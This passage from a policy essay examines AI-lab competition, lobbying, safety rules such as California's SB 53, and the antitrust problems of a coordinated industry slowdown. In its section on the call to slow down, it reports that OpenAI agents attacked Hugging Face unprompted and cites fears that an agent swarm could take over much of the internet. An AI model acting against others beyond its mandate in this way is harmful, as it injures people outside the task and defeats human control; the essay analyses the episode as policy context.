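A crash would also bring back the hiring deals, in which a tech giant recruits a lab's researchers and licenses the models from what remains of the company. Researchers can leave within weeks, long before an authority finishes a review. American agencies would therefore need to decide before a crash whether to treat such a deal as a merger, as the CMA did with Inflection.

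*After the AI Crash*, a policy plan published by Vanderbilt University in March 2026, proposes going beyond merger law. Congress would turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and separate AI businesses from one another, as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial from investment banking. A public cloud could help new labs survive, because in a crash the largest tech companies would otherwise be the most likely buyers of the cheap chips. Congress would have to fund it, possibly during a recession.

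A strict merger policy also has drawbacks in a crash. If regulators block the only buyer with money, a lab may close and its customers may lose a product they like. Investors who expect this will put less into new labs, since selling to a giant is one way to get their money back. These drawbacks are probably worth accepting to stop a merger between two of the three leading labs, which would leave customers with very few close substitutes. Blocking a giant from buying the seventh-best lab is harder to justify, and regulators who blocked every such sale could end up with fewer competitors than if they had allowed some.

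## Political influence, safety rules and agreements among labs

A company that is barred from buying its rivals can still try to change the rules. Stiglitz's last premise is that economic power becomes political power, which firms use to protect their position. If that is true of AI, we would expect the leading companies to spend money on politics and to get rules that keep newcomers out or let existing labs compete less.

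### What AI companies spend on politics

In disclosures to Congress, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Each reported about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, reported $24 million in 2024 and $26 million in 2025. OpenAI spent about 0.02 per cent of its 2025 revenue on federal lobbying, so the spending would pay for itself if it made a favourable law even slightly more likely. The disclosures leave out state lobbying, advertising and grants to think tanks.

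Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. Much of it came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Meta reportedly set aside $65 million for state elections in 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

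Some of this money supports opposing policies. Leading the Future wants one federal law to override stricter state laws, while Anthropic has supported several of those state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what Congress had refused.

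### Safety rules as a barrier to entry

A safety rule keeps newcomers out if it costs a small lab about as much as a large one. Suppose that testing, reports and auditors cost every developer $10 million a year. If Anthropic kept earning $17 billion a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would pay about 0.015 per cent of its annual revenue, while a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would pay half of it. Like a compulsory copyright payment, the rule would hurt small developers more than frontier labs.

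A licence is a higher barrier because a newcomer needs permission before it can earn anything. An existing lab can keep selling its old model while officials examine the new one, but a start-up whose only model is under review has nothing to sell. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability.

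Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that the government should test advanced models and have the power to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In August David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that regulation can entrench companies or restrain them, depending on its content, and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies. Fortune (2026) reported the exchange.

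The same provision can weaken a safety rule and make it easier on newcomers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposal that would require a government evaluation before each release. The evaluators could not block a model, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could release it anyway. The institute objects that the rule would then constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to keep up. But the deadline also limits how long officials can keep a start-up's product off the market.

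### California's law on frontier models

Thresholds can spare small firms from safety rules. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training, so such a run takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. A developer with that budget can also afford to comply with the law's paperwork requirements.

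Every developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. MiniMax takes in far less and would be exempt from the plan requirement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes.

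The compute threshold will cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, the $140 million run will cost about $18 million in five years. The revenue threshold will still exempt small firms from the heavier duties, and under the law, a state agency is to recommend updates to the law's definitions.

A compute threshold can also miss strong models that took relatively little compute to train. DeepSeek's V3 used roughly a thirtieth of the compute that triggers SB 53. If the law affects competition at all, it therefore slightly favours fast followers over leaders.

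The industry probably weakened California's rules more than it strengthened them. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. According to the AI Now Institute, Anthropic also opposed it at first, then gave it hedged support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest models. Amodei has since named SB 53 among the state laws that Anthropic backed. A lab trying to keep out newcomers would have wanted the rules to cover smaller models and impose heavier duties.

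### The call to slow down

The argument changed in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the labs slow down together. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

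Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between labs was "legally challenging" and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow it.

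Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). But Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver before working on safety. The two positions are compatible, because a lab can admit evaluators or delay its own model without permission, but may need permission to promise a rival that it will delay.

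Critics responded within days. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said in a speech that companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was currently winning the race.

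On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which could harm people who pay for chatbots. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

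Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Axios journalist Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

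The companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build barriers against competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

If three oil companies agree to pump less, the price rises just as it would if they had agreed to raise it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act therefore treats an agreement between rivals to limit output much like price-fixing. If the agreement serves no purpose except to reduce competition, courts call it a naked restraint and condemn it without hearing the companies' reasons. They judge other agreements case by case, under what lawyers call the rule of reason.

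Better models are a form of output for AI labs. The US government treated improvements to cars the same way in 1969, when it accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to make such agreements.

Competing on quality gives labs a reason to want a slowdown even if they never discuss prices. In the earlier worked example, with $100 billion of customer spending, γ at 4 and three equal labs, each lab earns $11.1 billion before development costs and spends $7.4 billion on development, which leaves $3.7 billion. If all three halve their development spending, none of them loses customers to the others, and each lab's profit doubles to $7.4 billion. Customers pay the same for models worth about 16 per cent less to them. These figures would be the same whether the labs agreed to slow down for safety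 or for profit.

The companies may not be able to justify the pact by its safety benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

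The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court has held since 2007 that similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough without facts that suggest they agreed. Asking the government for a law or a waiver doesn't break antitrust law either, even if the law would hurt competitors. The models on sale also show little sign of a slowdown, since a new one had broken the record on Epoch AI's index by mid-November.

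Even a weak antitrust claim can discourage cooperation among labs, because private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the service worth 10 per cent less for a year. Their loss is $240 million, so the labs could owe $720 million.

### Does competition make AI less safe?

Supporters of an antitrust waiver think competition stops labs from making delays that all of them would accept if they acted together. Suppose that testing a model for three more months would prevent $5 billion of expected damage to the public, of which the lab itself would bear only $500 million. A lab that waited alone would lose $2 billion of business to its rivals, while labs that waited together would lose almost nothing. No lab would wait alone, though all of them would accept a joint delay. A safety researcher who left Anthropic in September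 wrote that colleagues at AI companies felt "trapped in a race", according to AP. In June, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

Competition may also reduce some risks. The EU's top antitrust official made that argument, while an American official wanted to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). If customers can leave an unsafe product, its maker has a reason to improve it. That works for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for an agent that attacks people who aren't its customers.

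Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders depends on which developers it binds. If it held every developer to the same pace, it would preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast, and Anthropic's compute contracts lend that argument some support.

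A limit that applied only to the strongest models would instead help followers catch up. Followers are about four months behind, so the gap in quality would soon narrow if the leaders improved half as fast. Amodei mainly wants to limit AI that builds its own successors, which is also the development most likely to leave followers behind permanently. On competition grounds alone, followers like Moonshot should welcome that limit.

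Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei's proposal gives some reason to doubt that, because its first step raised no antitrust problem and Anthropic carried it out. But the scope of an exemption matters more here than the motives of those requesting it, since a broad one would also cover companies with worse motives.

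### Ways to allow cooperation without an exemption

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November, collects antitrust experts' written answers to a question about labs that agree to slow down for safety. It doesn't tally the answers, but most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for setting anticompetitive standards. Another warned that if officials could sacrifice competition for safety, they might soon sacrifice it for any other goal.

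Several of the experts favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to sue over a plan they have described. A letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have stopped the subscribers' suit, but requesting one would make the labs write down exactly what they intend to do. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes like this leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. Lawfare published a proposal that the agencies confirm they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, and that Congress create safe harbours.

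These measures suit shared tests and warnings about dangerous behaviour but are poorly suited to limiting the pace of development, because that most resembles a limit on output. Another respondent to the Chamber preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers have shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe by themselves.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress set the speed limits, the labs would not need an agreement with each other, so they would have no antitrust problem. Congress could also exempt small developers, which the leading labs would have no reason to do in a private pact. The danger is that the leading labs would help write the law, as Stiglitz would expect.

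### How much protection the money has bought

The companies have been most successful at avoiding rules. California replaced a demanding bill with a mild one, Trump moved against state laws, and the White House accord relies on voluntary promises. This fits Stiglitz's complaint that technology companies' power has blocked regulation. Nvidia also won a valuable concession in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let it sell H200 chips to China after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

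None of this clearly entrenches the frontier labs, though. The lack of a safety rule helps a start-up at least as much as it helps OpenAI. The labs have not obtained the rules that would have protected them, licensing and an antitrust exemption. Three days after Amodei's essay, the head of the agency that enforces antitrust law publicly accused AI companies of trying to insulate themselves.

Their failure doesn't prove that money has little influence, because wealthy investors and companies were also on the other side. Andreessen Horowitz funds start-ups that strict rules would burden, and Meta has to catch up with the leaders. When the banks lobbied to end the separation of commercial from investment banking, most large banks wanted the same thing. AI companies don't yet agree on what they want, and their disagreement happens to protect newcomers. A wave of mergers could end that disagreement,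 because a smaller number of companies could agree more easily on what to ask for.
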